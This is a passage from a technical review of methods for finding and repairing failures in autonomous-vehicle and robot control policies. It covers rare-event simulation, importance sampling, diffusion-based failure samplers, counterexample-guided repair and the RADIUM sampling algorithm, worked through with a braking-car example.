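In about 10% of its emergency stops, the braking car stops less than 2.5 m from the obstacle or hits it. In about 10% of those stops, it gets within 0.85 m or hits it, and about a quarter of this smaller group are collisions. The estimated collision rate per emergency stop is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Estimating a rate of one in a million this way would take six levels of 10% each. If all runs were independent, 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. Direct simulation would need about 10⁸ runs for the same error.

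The difficulty is obtaining runs that start beyond a level. Drawing them from the prior would waste 90% of the runs at the second stage and 99.999% at the sixth. Splitting therefore copies the runs that got past the level and varies the copies by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which works as follows:

1. Start from a φ that lies beyond the current level.
2. Make a small random change to get a candidate φ′, and run the simulator.
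3. If φ′ falls short of the level, stay at φ.
4. Otherwise move to φ′ with probability min(1, p(φ′)/p(φ)), or else stay.

When the level is J*, the values the chain visits follow the failure distribution in the long run. From μ = 0.55, for example, the chain never moves to 0.57, where the car stops in time, and it accepts a proposed move to 0.54 about 54% of the time. The chain uses only the ratio of two prior densities, so the unknown P_fail cancels out. For the same reason, the chain alone gives the kinds of failure and their proportions but not the failure rate, which comes from the fraction of runs that pass each level.

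A chain can also stay in one kind of failure. A toy problem that Delecki and colleagues use has two standard normal parameters, and a run fails when x₁ ≥ 3 and x₀ is either at least 3 or at most −3. The two failure regions are equally likely and lie six standard deviations apart. A chain that moves half a standard deviation at a time would have to cross the gap between them, but every point in the gap is safe and step 3 rejects it. The chain reports one kind of failure and looks perfectly stable while doing so. (The exact rate here is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The paper lists 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, apparently a slip by a factor of ten.)

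Splitting reduces this risk by starting with many runs spread over the whole prior, but the few runs that survive a level may still all come from the same region. With hundreds of parameters, most random changes to a failing run undo the failure, so the changes have to be tiny and the chain hardly moves. Delecki and colleagues give this as a reason to look for other methods.

### Speed-ups in simulated traffic

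*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system. The car drove about 2 km of a simulated Californian highway with five other cars, which were controlled by a neural network trained on recorded human driving. The prior covered 404 of the network's weights, along with every car's starting position, heading and speed. A run counted as dangerous when the time left before a collision fell below a threshold.

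They found their proposal with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous ones (here 1%), fits the proposal to those and repeats. With roughly 500 parameters they had to keep the weights under control, so they let the mean of each network weight move by no more than 0.01. For a car that steered by laser scanner, the results at the strictest threshold were:

| Method | Runs for the estimate | Dangerous runs per million |
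|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

The paper reports a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, measured by the number of dangerous runs. This figure excludes the 500,000 runs used to find this proposal. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5 per million, which is better than the 8.9 from importance sampling. Importance sampling compares better for a second car that steered by camera, where the search took 20,000 runs and the estimate 50,000. It cut the standard error from 46 to 18 per million at the rarest threshold, but did slightly worse than plain sampling at the least rare one.

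Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, report far larger gains. In their simulator, the surrounding cars mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a trained neural network. A time step at which every car drives normally contributes a factor of 1 to the weight, so only a few steps make the weight vary, which partly solves the problem of long products.

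Training that network was hard because it could learn nothing about crashes from harmless moments, which make up nearly all of traffic. The researchers dropped these moments from the training data, which is why the method is called "dense" reinforcement learning. In one comparison this removed 99.3% of time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. For estimating rates, they rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimate rather than just for causing crashes. One variant, which gathered its training data with the policy it was learning, caused more and more crashes during training but still underestimated the crash rate.

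On 400 m of two-lane highway, plain sampling needed 1.9 × 10⁸ runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The trained traffic needed 9.1 × 10⁴ on average, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25 km drives, it needed 940 times fewer. A real car was then tested on two tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. With the trained traffic, the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million with normal traffic. The normal-traffic figures are hypothetical, because nobody could drive that many tests on a track.

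These counts again leave out the training. But the same trained traffic, unchanged, also sped up testing of a second driving model about a thousandfold, so developers can spread the training over many tests. The match with plain sampling shows that the method recovers the crash rate of the simulated traffic. The simulations varied the other vehicles' movements and the road layout, but not the weather.

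### Generative failure samplers

The cross-entropy method usually fits a simple distribution such as a bell curve, which suits one compact group of failures. Several recent samplers instead use a diffusion model, a type of neural network also used in image generators, which learns to turn random noise into samples from a complicated distribution. Diffusion-based failure sampling, by Delecki and colleagues, starts with runs from the prior, trains the model on the most dangerous of them, generates more dangerous ones and repeats. Its threshold tightens step by step, as in splitting.

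The diffusion model was judged by three measures: the share of generated runs that fail; density, which is high when the generated failures lie where true failures (from plain sampling) are common; and coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated failure close by. On the lunar lander, 67% of the diffusion model's runs failed, with a density of 0.65 and a coverage of 0.88. With adaptive stress testing, 91% of runs failed, but density was only 0.11 and coverage 0.03. The cross-entropy method found no failures.

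*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to varying starting positions at a four-way intersection, where sensor noise causes the crashes. Its baseline was 771 million plain simulation runs, which took a computer cluster three weeks.

| Other car comes from | Crash rate, plain sampling | Share of generated runs that crash | Ratio |
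|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.3% | 147,000 |
| West | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94% | 430 |
| East | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 170 |
| North | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.48% | 6 |

A single speed-up figure for this method would mean very little. From the north, the cross-entropy method even produced more crashes (1.3%), but its coverage was about half as good.

All of these drivers were simple academic models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of Torc Robotics' commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. They added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the 3/N rule shows only that the rate is below 0.15%. The diffusion sampler, after 1,000 training runs, produced nine collisions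 in 300 runs. Avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck is capable of, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of its runs, but these collisions tended to follow one pattern.

None of these percentages is a failure rate. To estimate one from the generated failures, an engineer would have to weight each failure by p(φ)/q(φ), and the density q(φ) is much harder to calculate for a diffusion model than for a bell curve. All three studies used the diffusion model to generate examples of failures and plain sampling to estimate the rates.

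### How much the rate depends on the prior

Every method above estimates the failure rate under an assumed prior, so an error in the prior makes the estimate wrong too. If the standard deviation of the braking car's friction is 0.07 instead of 0.05, a difference few people would notice in a table of friction measurements, the boundary of the failure set is only 2.0 standard deviations below the mean. The failure rate then rises from 0.0025 to 0.022, or from one collision in 400 emergency stops to one in 45.

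A modest set of measurements would also leave the failure rate uncertain. If an engineer measures friction on 20 roads and finds a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.038 to 0.073. Even if the mean is exactly right, the failure rate could then be anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.027, a factor of about 250. The 10% error left after 320 importance-sampled runs is tiny by comparison, so the money would be better spent on measuring more roads than on more runs.

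Published failure rates are often based on less evidence than 20 measurements. Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise at their intersection "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". This is fine for comparing samplers, but the resulting crash rates don't describe any actual car. O'Kelly and colleagues fit their prior to recorded traffic, and they say that the rate is meaningful only to the extent that such a fit is possible.

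Warner and colleagues treat their prior as an upper bound on the noise, so they don't measure it. They argue that a sensor meeting the accuracy requirement makes errors no larger than the simulated ones, so the truck should be at least as safe in reality as in simulation. I would want more evidence before accepting this, partly because their prior also treats the errors at successive time steps as independent.

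A real sensor may report a vehicle's position with the same one-metre error for several seconds. Delecki and colleagues found that steady offsets like this made their lunar lander drift off its pad. Such an error can meet the accuracy requirement at every step but is extremely improbable under this prior, so the true collision rate could be higher than the supposed bound.

Importance sampling lets an engineer try other priors without running new simulations. The simulated runs stay the same and only the weights change, as Lipkis and Agogino point out. Changing the prior's standard deviation to 0.07 raises the braking car's weight at μ = 0.55 from 0.011 to 0.073, and the engineer can calculate the new failure rate from the same 320 runs. The engineer can report failure rates for a range of plausible priors this way, as long as the proposal covers the failures that each prior makes likely.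 But reweighting cannot account for a kind of event that the simulator never varied.

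## Repairing a policy with the failures found

Once a search has found counterexamples φ₁, …, φ_N, repair means finding new parameters θ that solve

minimise D(θ, θ₀) subject to J(θ, φᵢ) < J* for every i from 1 to N

Here θ₀ stands for the original parameters, and D measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives two common choices for D: the distance between the old and new parameters, and the error on the original training task. Without such a term, the braking car could pass every test by never moving.

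Designers want J(θ, φ) < J* for every φ in some range, so a policy that passes every counterexample on the list can still fail at another φ in that range.

For the braking car, θ₀ is a speed of 15 m/s and a braking point of 25 m. At the counterexample μ = 0.50, the car needs 27.4 m to stop, so a braking point of 27.5 m is just enough. Moving the braking point to 30 m leaves a margin.

| Braking point | Car hits the obstacle below | Simulated failure rate |
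|---|---|---|
| 25 m | μ ≈ 0.56 | 1 in 400 |
| 27.5 m | μ ≈ 0.50 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30 m | μ ≈ 0.45 | 3 in 10 million |

Driving at 14.2 m/s and still braking at 25 m would also fix the counterexample. Which repair is closer to the original policy depends on how D weights changes in braking point relative to changes in speed. The lower speed would lengthen every journey, while the new braking point matters only when there is an obstacle ahead.

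Braking at 30 m also makes the car brake more often. The car covers the extra 5 m in a third of a second, and it now brakes for pedestrians who step out of the lane in that time, which the original car would not have done. The repaired car's failure rate also depends more heavily on the prior. Raising the standard deviation of friction from 0.05 to 0.07 made the original car fail about nine times as often, but it makes the repaired car fail about 600 times as often, at a rate of 1.7 in 10,000.

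### Repair and its alternatives

Engineers can also discard the policy and train a new one. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, compare this to rewriting a program from scratch whenever a test fails. Training a new policy takes more computation than repairing the old one, and earlier test results don't apply to the new policy because it has its own failures.

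Domain randomisation trains the policy on random draws from the prior to minimise the average cost E[J(θ, φ)]. It needs no list of failures and prepares the policy for ordinary variation. But the braking car would collide in only about 25 of 10,000 random emergency stops. Because these collisions have little influence on the average, repair concentrates the training on them.

A run-time safety filter leaves the policy unchanged. It checks each action just before the machine carries it out and substitutes a safer one if the action looks dangerous. This can protect against failures that nobody has listed, but the filter has to recognise danger from what the machine can observe. A filter for the braking car would need to estimate the friction of the road ahead. Because the policy doesn't improve, the filter also has to correct the same weakness every time it shows up.

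### Retraining on counterexamples

The most direct repair is to add the counterexamples to the training data and train the existing policy further. If the policy learned by imitation, someone also has to demonstrate what the robot should have done from the state in which it failed, because the failed run contains no correct action to imitate.

Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, automate this with a language-model agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One round works as follows:

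1. The robot's policy attempts its tasks in a simulator, and the system records the failed runs.
2. The agent groups recurring failures into kinds. For each kind it writes one program that detects the failure and another that recovers from it.
3. The system accepts a recovery program only if it works in at least 70% of failure states that the agent did not use while writing it.
4. The accepted program runs from the recorded failure states and from slightly altered copies of them. Only successful recoveries become training data.
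5. The policy trains on equal parts of recoveries and original demonstrations.

After two rounds of repair, the average success rate without the agent's help rose from 79% to 93% on RoboTwin, a set of 50 tabletop tasks for two-armed robots. It rose from 79% to 91% on ten kitchen tasks and from 23% to 34% on six long household tasks. The RoboTwin policy had already trained on randomised demonstrations, so repair removed failures that remained after domain randomisation. All tests were in simulation.

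For one household task, picking up trash, the researchers compared several kinds of added data, each about nine to ten hours long.

| Added data | Goal conditions met | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 43% |
| Successful runs not aimed at failures | 64% | 35% |
| Separate recovery program for each failure | 27% | 20% |
| One program per kind of failure | 76% | 50% |
| One program per kind, plus altered copies | 84% | 58% |

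Each row is based on only 40 test runs, so the difference between 43% and 58% could be chance. The drop to 20% is less likely to be chance. Qi and colleagues attribute it to inconsistent demonstrations. The robot can reach the same position with many combinations of arm, trunk and base movements, and separately written programs used different combinations for similar failures. Demonstrations that each correct a failure can therefore make bad training data when combined.

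The method in *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trains the policy only on the segments of a run in which a correcting skill had control and succeeded. A run that fails and then recovers includes the mistakes that led to the failure, so a policy that imitates the whole run learns them too.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training combines search and training in a single min-max problem:

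min over θ of max over φ in Φ of J(θ, φ)

Φ is the set of environment parameters that the adversary may choose from. In each training step, the adversary searches Φ for the φ with the highest cost under the current policy. The training algorithm then adjusts θ to lower the cost at that φ.

The result depends strongly on Φ. If the adversary may pick any friction from 0.50 to 0.90, the braking car is safe with a braking point of 27.5 m. If Φ extends down to 0.10, roughly the friction of ice, the car has to brake 119 m before every obstacle, even on dry roads. The min-max problem does not account for how likely each φ is, so a very rare condition can determine how the car behaves in ordinary driving.

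Boetius and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from repair, which treats the requirement as a constraint. Adversarial training keeps lowering the worst cost after it drops below the threshold, possibly making ordinary driving worse. Repair requires no further changes once the policy meets the requirement.

### Alternating search and repair

Counterexample-guided repair keeps a growing list of failures and repeats two steps:

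1. Search for counterexamples to the current policy and add them to the list.
2. Find the policy closest to the original that passes the whole list.

The repair loop ends when the search finds no new counterexamples. If the search uses a verifier, which is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists, the final policy meets the requirement everywhere in the chosen range. Most detailed simulators allow only a falsifier, which may miss some counterexamples, so the final policy may still fail somewhere in that range.

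The loop may also never end. Suppose the braking car must handle every friction from 0.45 upwards. If the search returns the worst case, μ = 0.45, a single repair that moves the braking point to 30 m is enough. If it instead returns 0.55, then 0.525, then 0.5125, and keeps halving the distance to 0.50, the smallest repairs move the braking point to about 25.4 m, 26.3 m and 26.9 m. Each of these frictions is a counterexample to the policy before it, but the braking point approaches 27.4 m and never reaches 30 m.

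Boetius and colleagues use a similar sequence to prove that the loop can run forever, even for a very simple model, if the search may return any counterexample. Their other results assume that the search always returns the worst one.

| What the loop repairs | Counterexamples | Certain to end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models, linear requirements | worst | yes |
| Single neurons, linear requirements | worst | yes |
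| Neural networks, bounded inputs | worst | unresolved in 2023 |
| Neural networks, unbounded inputs | worst | no |
| Any model | any | no |

In both positive results, the loop runs out of new counterexamples because the worst case always lies at one of the finitely many corners of the permitted range. The braking car behaves this way because its worst case is always the lowest permitted friction. For a larger neural network, the worst case can lie anywhere inside the range and can move with every repair.

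Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digit recognition, and found little benefit in having the verifier search for the worst counterexample. Stopping at the first one usually took more rounds, but the repair usually finished sooner. Using a fast falsifier first and leaving only the remaining cases to the verifier sped up the digit network's repair considerably.

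These results concern networks that turn one input into one output. A policy acts many times in a row, so checking one change to θ takes a whole simulated run, and gradients can grow out of control as they pass back through those steps. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes training a second network, a safety critic, to predict the policy's smallest safety margin over a run from a given starting state. Each repair step can then use the critic's prediction instead of running the simulator.

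The critic can be wrong, so the method also repairs the critic until it classifies the known counterexamples as unsafe. Repairing the critic can make the method loop. If the critic no longer classifies the original policy's unsafe runs as unsafe, the policy can return to its original parameters and the process starts over. Boetius and Leue suggest preventing this by keeping those runs in the critic's training data. They did not test the method in experiments.

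### Edits that provably correct listed inputs

Retraining does not guarantee that the policy will pass even the cases it trained on. Some methods do guarantee this, by editing the policy directly. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) does so for policies made of decision trees. Each tree sends a state to one of its leaves through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the leaf holds a score for each possible action. The policy adds up the scores from all trees and takes the action with the highest total.

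Repairing a policy requires first finding the decision that caused the failure, since a failed run may also contain many sound decisions. A fault here means an action that can take the system from a state where safety can still be guaranteed to one where it no longer can. For example, several seconds before a crash, a car may already be going too fast to stop in time, and the fault is the decision to go that fast.

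The repair changes the leaf scores as little as possible in total, under the condition that the faulty action no longer wins. Suppose two trees score the actions in a faulty state like this:

| | Keep driving | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Tree 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Lowering tree 1's score for "keep driving" from 0.6 to 0.29 brings the total to 0.59, and the policy brakes. Only two leaves affect this decision, so the solver can ignore the others. Other states that reach the edited leaf also get the new score, which may correct similar faults or make correct decisions wrong. If two faulty states reach the same leaf in every tree but need different actions, no choice of scores can fix both, so the method adds a tree that separates them.

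A neural network isn't divided into separate parts, so any of its weights may affect any output. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) explains why this makes exact repair hard. In a common type of network, the output is made up of linear pieces. Changing a weight alters the slope of a piece and shifts the boundaries between pieces, so the output for a given input can respond non-linearly to the change.

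Their solution uses two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines which piece applies to an input, while the repair edits one layer of the other copy, which calculates the output. The output then depends linearly on the edits, and a standard solver can find the smallest edit of that layer that corrects every listed input. In their example, a small network produces −0.5 for one input and −1 for another, and the repair has to bring these outputs into the ranges −1 to −0.8 and −0.2 to 0. With changes a, b and c to three of the weights, the outputs become

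−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

Setting a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0 brings them to −0.8 and −0.2, the nearest ends of the two ranges.

The guarantee covers single decisions, not whole runs. After a corrected decision, the system enters states it did not reach before, and the policy may make a new mistake there. Cascioli and colleagues therefore alternate between editing the policy and testing it again. They prove that this loop ends with a safe policy if the number of possible states is finite, a safe policy exists, and time and memory are unlimited. In their experiments, which limited time and memory, a verifier confirmed that the final policy was safe in six of the 21 problems listed.

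### Repair and retest in Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues at Graz University of Technology tried a complete cycle of testing and repair on reinforcement-learning policies that play *Super Mario Bros.* from screen images. Losing a life counted as a failure. A search program first looked for a way through each level, backing up whenever Mario died. The places it backed up to became the test cases, because Mario could either die or survive from there.

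To repair a policy, the researchers collected successful runs near the places where it had failed. They mixed these with the policy's own recent play, and gradually raised the share of successful runs from zero to half so that the training data would not change abruptly. For comparison, they trained the same policy for another 15,000 games without repair. The repair also used 15,000 games, with 5,000 to generate the successful runs and 5,000 for each of two repair rounds.

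On level 3, extended training did not make the policy safer. The first repair round brought the share of failed tests close to zero, but the policy still scored badly because it kept failing at a place no test covered. The researchers added successful runs from that place, and the second round raised the score while failed tests remained rare. On level 4, the first round fixed most known failures but caused so many new ones that the policy became less safe overall. After the second round, one test still failed in three of the five repetitions.

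They also repaired a policy that crosses rooms with lava in a simple grid world. Afterwards, it failed 0.62% of tests. The paper's text gives a failure rate of 16% before the repair, but the accompanying chart's scale ends at about 3%, so the actual improvement may be much smaller.

The comparison supports targeted repair over longer training, at least in these games. But the same tests were used to select the repair data and measure the result, which can be misleading, as level 3 shows.

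### Four ways a repair goes wrong

Counterexamples become outdated after a repair because they describe the old policy's failures. The braking car passes at μ = 0.50 after its repair, so repeating that test does not reveal the failures that remain below 0.45. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, detectors attributed at least 94% of the original policies' failed runs to the right kind of failure, but only 54% to 72% of the failed runs after the first round of repair.

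The remedy is to search for failures again after every repair. When the agent revised its detectors using the new failures, the figure returned to at least 93%. Some of these failures had been unreachable before the repair. In a canning task, for example, the robot got better at taking a jar out of a cabinet, so it had more chances to fail at opening the jar.

**New failures can appear elsewhere** after a repair, as on level 4 of the Mario game. Engineers guard against this with a regression suite, a fixed collection of earlier tests that every new version has to pass. The suite should include old counterexamples, because a later repair may bring them back, and runs in which the old policy did well. *RoboEvo²* (2026) applies such a rule to the skills of a robot's control software, keeping an edit only if the full task succeeds and earlier successes that used the edited skill still succeed.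 A regression suite checks only the cases it contains, so a fresh search for failures is still necessary.

**The policy overfits the listed cases.** Cascioli and colleagues show this with a deliberately narrow repair that forbids each faulty action only in the state where it occurred. In one delivery problem, this repair corrected 14,185 faults, but the policy was still unsafe from 80.9% of starting states, the same share as before. Editing the leaf scores for the same faults reduced that share to 0.3%. In most problems, including this one, they measured safety from starting states that the repair had not used, which is the right way to detect overfitting.

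The training data for a repair can mix altered copies of a counterexample with ordinary demonstrations. The altered copies teach the policy to handle similar situations, and the demonstrations make it less likely to apply the correction where it does not belong. Testing the policy on cases held out of the repair can then show whether the correction generalizes.

**Ordinary performance falls.** Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that a network trained only on its mistakes may forget what it learned from the original data. A closeness penalty counters this by charging the repair for every departure from the old policy:

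minimise Σ max(0, J(θ, φᵢ) − J*) + λ·D(θ, θ₀)

The weight λ sets how strongly changes to the policy are penalized, and a λ that is too large can leave the failure in place. For the braking car with the single counterexample μ = 0.50, let D be the square of the change in the braking point in metres. With λ = 0.5, the best braking point is 26 m, and the car still hits the obstacle because the penalty on a larger change would outweigh its benefit. With λ = 0.1, the best braking point is 27.4 m, exactly at the threshold, so the engineer needs to add a small margin.

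Small changes to the parameters can still cause large changes in behaviour. Cascioli and colleagues kept their edits to the leaf scores as small as possible, but in one puzzle with eight blocks the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 91.8% to 37.3%. The repaired policy avoided unsafe states by going round in circles. They describe this puzzle as the only case in which improving safety reduced performance, but their results also show a drop from 17.2% to 13.8% in an icy-road problem. In three other problems the policy never reached the goal before or after the repair, so those results cannot show whether the repair reduced performance.

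Engineers should measure ordinary performance directly, on runs drawn from the prior. They can also compare several repairs that all pass the counterexamples. RADIUM makes this easier by sampling many repaired policies instead of computing one.

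## RADIUM, a method that predicts and repairs in one loop

Dawson and Fan use random sampling both to find failures and to repair the policy. Dawson and colleagues extended the method in RADIUM, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025, to also handle policies that steer by camera images. The name stands for "Robustness via Adversarial Diversity using MCMC" (Markov chain Monte Carlo).

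### The two distributions

To predict failures, RADIUM draws environment parameters from

p_failure(φ; θ) ∝ p(φ) · exp(−[J* − J(θ, φ)]₊)

∝ means "proportional to", and [z]₊ equals z when z is positive and e^z − 1 when z is negative. The prior p(φ) gives more weight to likely conditions, and the exponential gives more weight to harmful ones. A run 2 below the threshold gets a factor of e⁻², or 0.14. Above the threshold the factor levels off at about 2.7, so a catastrophic crash gets little more weight than an ordinary one.

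This is a softened version of the failure distribution, because near misses keep some weight. How much they keep depends on the units of J. For the braking car, about one draw in eleven is a collision when J is in metres, but about nine in ten are when J is in tenths of a metre, because the exponential is then ten times as steep. An engineer therefore has to choose the scale of J as carefully as the threshold.

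The 2023 version used exp(J), which never levels off. For the braking car, that formula gives an icy friction of 0.10 about a hundred billion times the weight of 0.625, so the search would end up on ice that the prior all but rules out. RADIUM's formula avoids this by levelling off.

For repair, the roles are reversed. The failures φ₁, …, φ_n stay fixed, and RADIUM draws policies from

p_repair(θ; φ₁, …, φ_n) ∝ p(θ; θ₀) · exp(−(1/n)·Σ [J(θ, φᵢ) − J*]₊)

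The factor p(θ; θ₀) is highest at the original parameters θ₀ and keeps the repair close to them. The exponential favours policies that pass the predicted failures. Suppose the braking car has two, at frictions of 0.50 and 0.54, and p(θ; θ₀) is a bell curve around the original braking point of 25 m with a standard deviation of 2 m:

| Braking point | Closeness to original | Factor for the two failures | Product |
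|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 27.5 m | 0.46 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| 30 m | 0.04 | 2.60 | 0.11 |

A braking point of 27.5 m, which passes both cases, is therefore the most likely of the three. With a bell-curve prior, picking the peak of this distribution would be the same as retraining with a closeness penalty. Dawson and colleagues sample from the distribution instead because the extra variety gave better policies in their experiments.

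Because the formula averages over the predicted failures, a policy can rank highly while one known failure remains. If a policy passes nine of ten and exceeds the threshold by 3 in the tenth, that failure reduces the result only by a factor of e^(−0.3), or 0.74.

### One round of the algorithm

RADIUM starts with a small population of policies and another of environment parameters, usually five or ten of each, drawn from their priors. Round i of N then works as follows:

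1. Set the tempering τ = 1 − exp(−αi/N), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the bracketed cost terms in both distributions.
2. Move every policy several sampling steps through the repair distribution for the current failures.
3. Move every set of environment parameters several sampling steps through the failure distribution for the new policies.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest repair probability, along with the failures found for it. Because step 3 repeats in every round, the failures stay up to date as the policy changes. In the 2023 version, step 3 searched for failures of only the best current policy. RADIUM averages over the whole population of policies, which makes the distribution smoother.

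With α = 5 and 50 rounds, τ is 0.10 in the first round, 0.63 in the tenth and 0.99 in the last. Tempering helps the chains move between separate kinds of failure. Without it, safe conditions that end 10 below the threshold get a factor of e⁻¹⁰, so a chain will hardly ever cross them. At τ = 0.1, the factor is e⁻¹, and crossing is easy. However, Dawson and Fan found that none of their problems needed tempering to converge.

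RADIUM also replaces the sampler with plain gradient descent in the last rounds of some problems, for example the last 25 of 100 in a search task. Sampling noise helps the algorithm explore but leaves the final policy slightly worse than it could be, and gradient descent partly corrects this.

For the braking car, suppose step 2 gives 27.5 m. The new policy passes both old counterexamples. Step 3 searches for conditions that are hard for it, but with J in metres, only about 1% of the draws are collisions and the rest are near misses. The output is therefore a list of the hardest plausible conditions, and an engineer has to check which of them exceed J*.

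### How the sampler uses gradients

Steps 2 and 3 can use any sampling method. The standard choice is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA. From the current point x, which stands for either θ or φ, it proposes

x′ = x + ε·∇log p(x) + η

where p is the distribution to sample from, ∇log p(x) is the slope of its logarithm, ε is the step size, and η is random noise with variance 2ε in each direction. The slope pushes the chain towards more probable values, and the noise keeps it from settling on a single peak. MALA accepts the proposal with probability

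min(1, p(x′)·q(x | x′) / [p(x)·q(x′ | x)])

Here q(x′ | x) is the density for proposing x′ from x. The q terms correct for the push, which makes some moves more likely in one direction than in the other. Without the slope, the two q terms cancel and MALA becomes an ordinary random walk.

In the braking car example, the prior is flat at a friction of 0.70, so the slope of −23.4 comes entirely from the cost. With ε = 0.0005, the proposal shifts by −0.012 on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.032. At 0.60, the prior contributes a slope of +40, back towards ordinary roads, and the cost contributes −32. The chain therefore spends most of its time around 0.62, where the two slopes cancel.

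With one parameter, the gradient adds little because the noise in each step is larger than the gradient term. In the drone formation, however, moving in almost any random direction barely changes the cost function, so a random walk wastes most of its steps.

### Gradients through physics and camera images

A camera-based policy adds factors to the chain rule. A change in φ moves an object, which changes the image, then the network's output, then the next action, and so on through every later time step. Dawson and colleagues wrote their simulator in JAX, a programming framework that calculates these derivatives automatically. Calculating them requires storing intermediate results from the run, which takes a lot of memory.

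Some simulators, including many for robots that handle objects, find each new state by solving an optimisation problem. Applying the implicit function theorem to the solution is better than differentiating the solver's individual steps, which usually gives poor gradients. The theorem gives the sensitivity of a solution from the equations it satisfies.

Contact between hard objects remains difficult to differentiate. *One-Shot Real-to-Sim via End-to-End Differentiable Simulation and Rendering* (2024) lists three workarounds: replacing the contact model with a smoother one, using generalised gradients of the contact equations, and implicitly differentiating the solution of an optimisation problem.

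Images are hard to differentiate when objects hide one another. When the edge of an obstacle passes over a pixel, the pixel's colour jumps, so its ordinary derivative is zero or undefined. RADIUM's renderer describes shapes by the distance from each point to the nearest surface, and it can blur the scene so that colours change gradually at edges. This gives usable gradients, but the images are much simpler than a real camera's.

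Gradients also take time to compute. Dawson and colleagues measured single runs with and without them:

| Task | Without gradients | With gradients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drones in formation | 0.63 s | 0.71 s | 1.1 |
| Power grid with 57 nodes | 0.011 s | 0.014 s | 1.3 |
| Car on a highway, camera | 0.70 s | 1.72 s | 2.5 |
| Car at an intersection, camera | 2.22 s | 6.65 s | 3.0 |
| Drone among moving obstacles, camera | 0.39 s | 1.83 s | 4.7 |

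The paper's main claim is that gradients cut the number of iterations by up to half. At the intersection, where each run takes three times as long with gradients, half as many runs would still take 1.5 times as long overall. Gradients clearly help with the power grid and the drone formation, where they add little computing time. For camera-based policies, the case for gradients depends on whether the repaired policy is better, because the comparison gave every method the same number of samples rather than the same time.

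RADIUM's developers had to build their own environment because no available one combined differentiable physics with differentiable rendering. *One-Shot Real-to-Sim* combines the two to reconstruct a scene. *Differentiable Robot Rendering* (2024) provides gradients from images to a robot's joints but leaves the link to physics for future work. It also warns that unmodelled lighting could make its gradients noisy.

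### What the convergence theorem covers

Both papers prove that MALA needs few steps per round under three conditions:

- The cost is L-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- Outside a ball of radius R, the logarithm of the prior curves downwards by at least m in every direction.
- The prior curves more strongly than the cost, so m > L.

The number of steps for an error of at most ε is then

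Õ(d²·ln(1/ε))

Here ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the sample and target distributions assign to the same event, and d is the number of entries in θ or φ, whichever is larger. The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. A bound that grows only with the square of d would be very favorable for a problem with 1,280 parameters.

The condition m > L can easily fail for the braking car. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its curvature is 1/0.05² = 400. The curvature of the cost is 22.9/μ³, which is 67 at a friction of 0.70 and exceeds 400 only below 0.39. But if the prior's standard deviation is 0.10, its curvature drops to 100, and the cost's curvature exceeds that at every friction below 0.61. The condition then fails before the search reaches the collisions, which begin at 0.56.

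Smoothness is also hard to guarantee. The costs for the power grid and for pushing an object contain hinge terms whose slope jumps at a limit, and the formation cost, as written, takes a maximum over time, which has the same problem. These formulas seem to conflict with Dawson and Fan's statement that the assumption fails for rigid contact but holds for most of their experiments. MALA can still sample correctly with these costs, but the theorem doesn't establish how quickly.

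The biggest problem is in the constants. The proof in the 2023 appendix builds on Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, and its full bound contains the factor

e^(40LR²)

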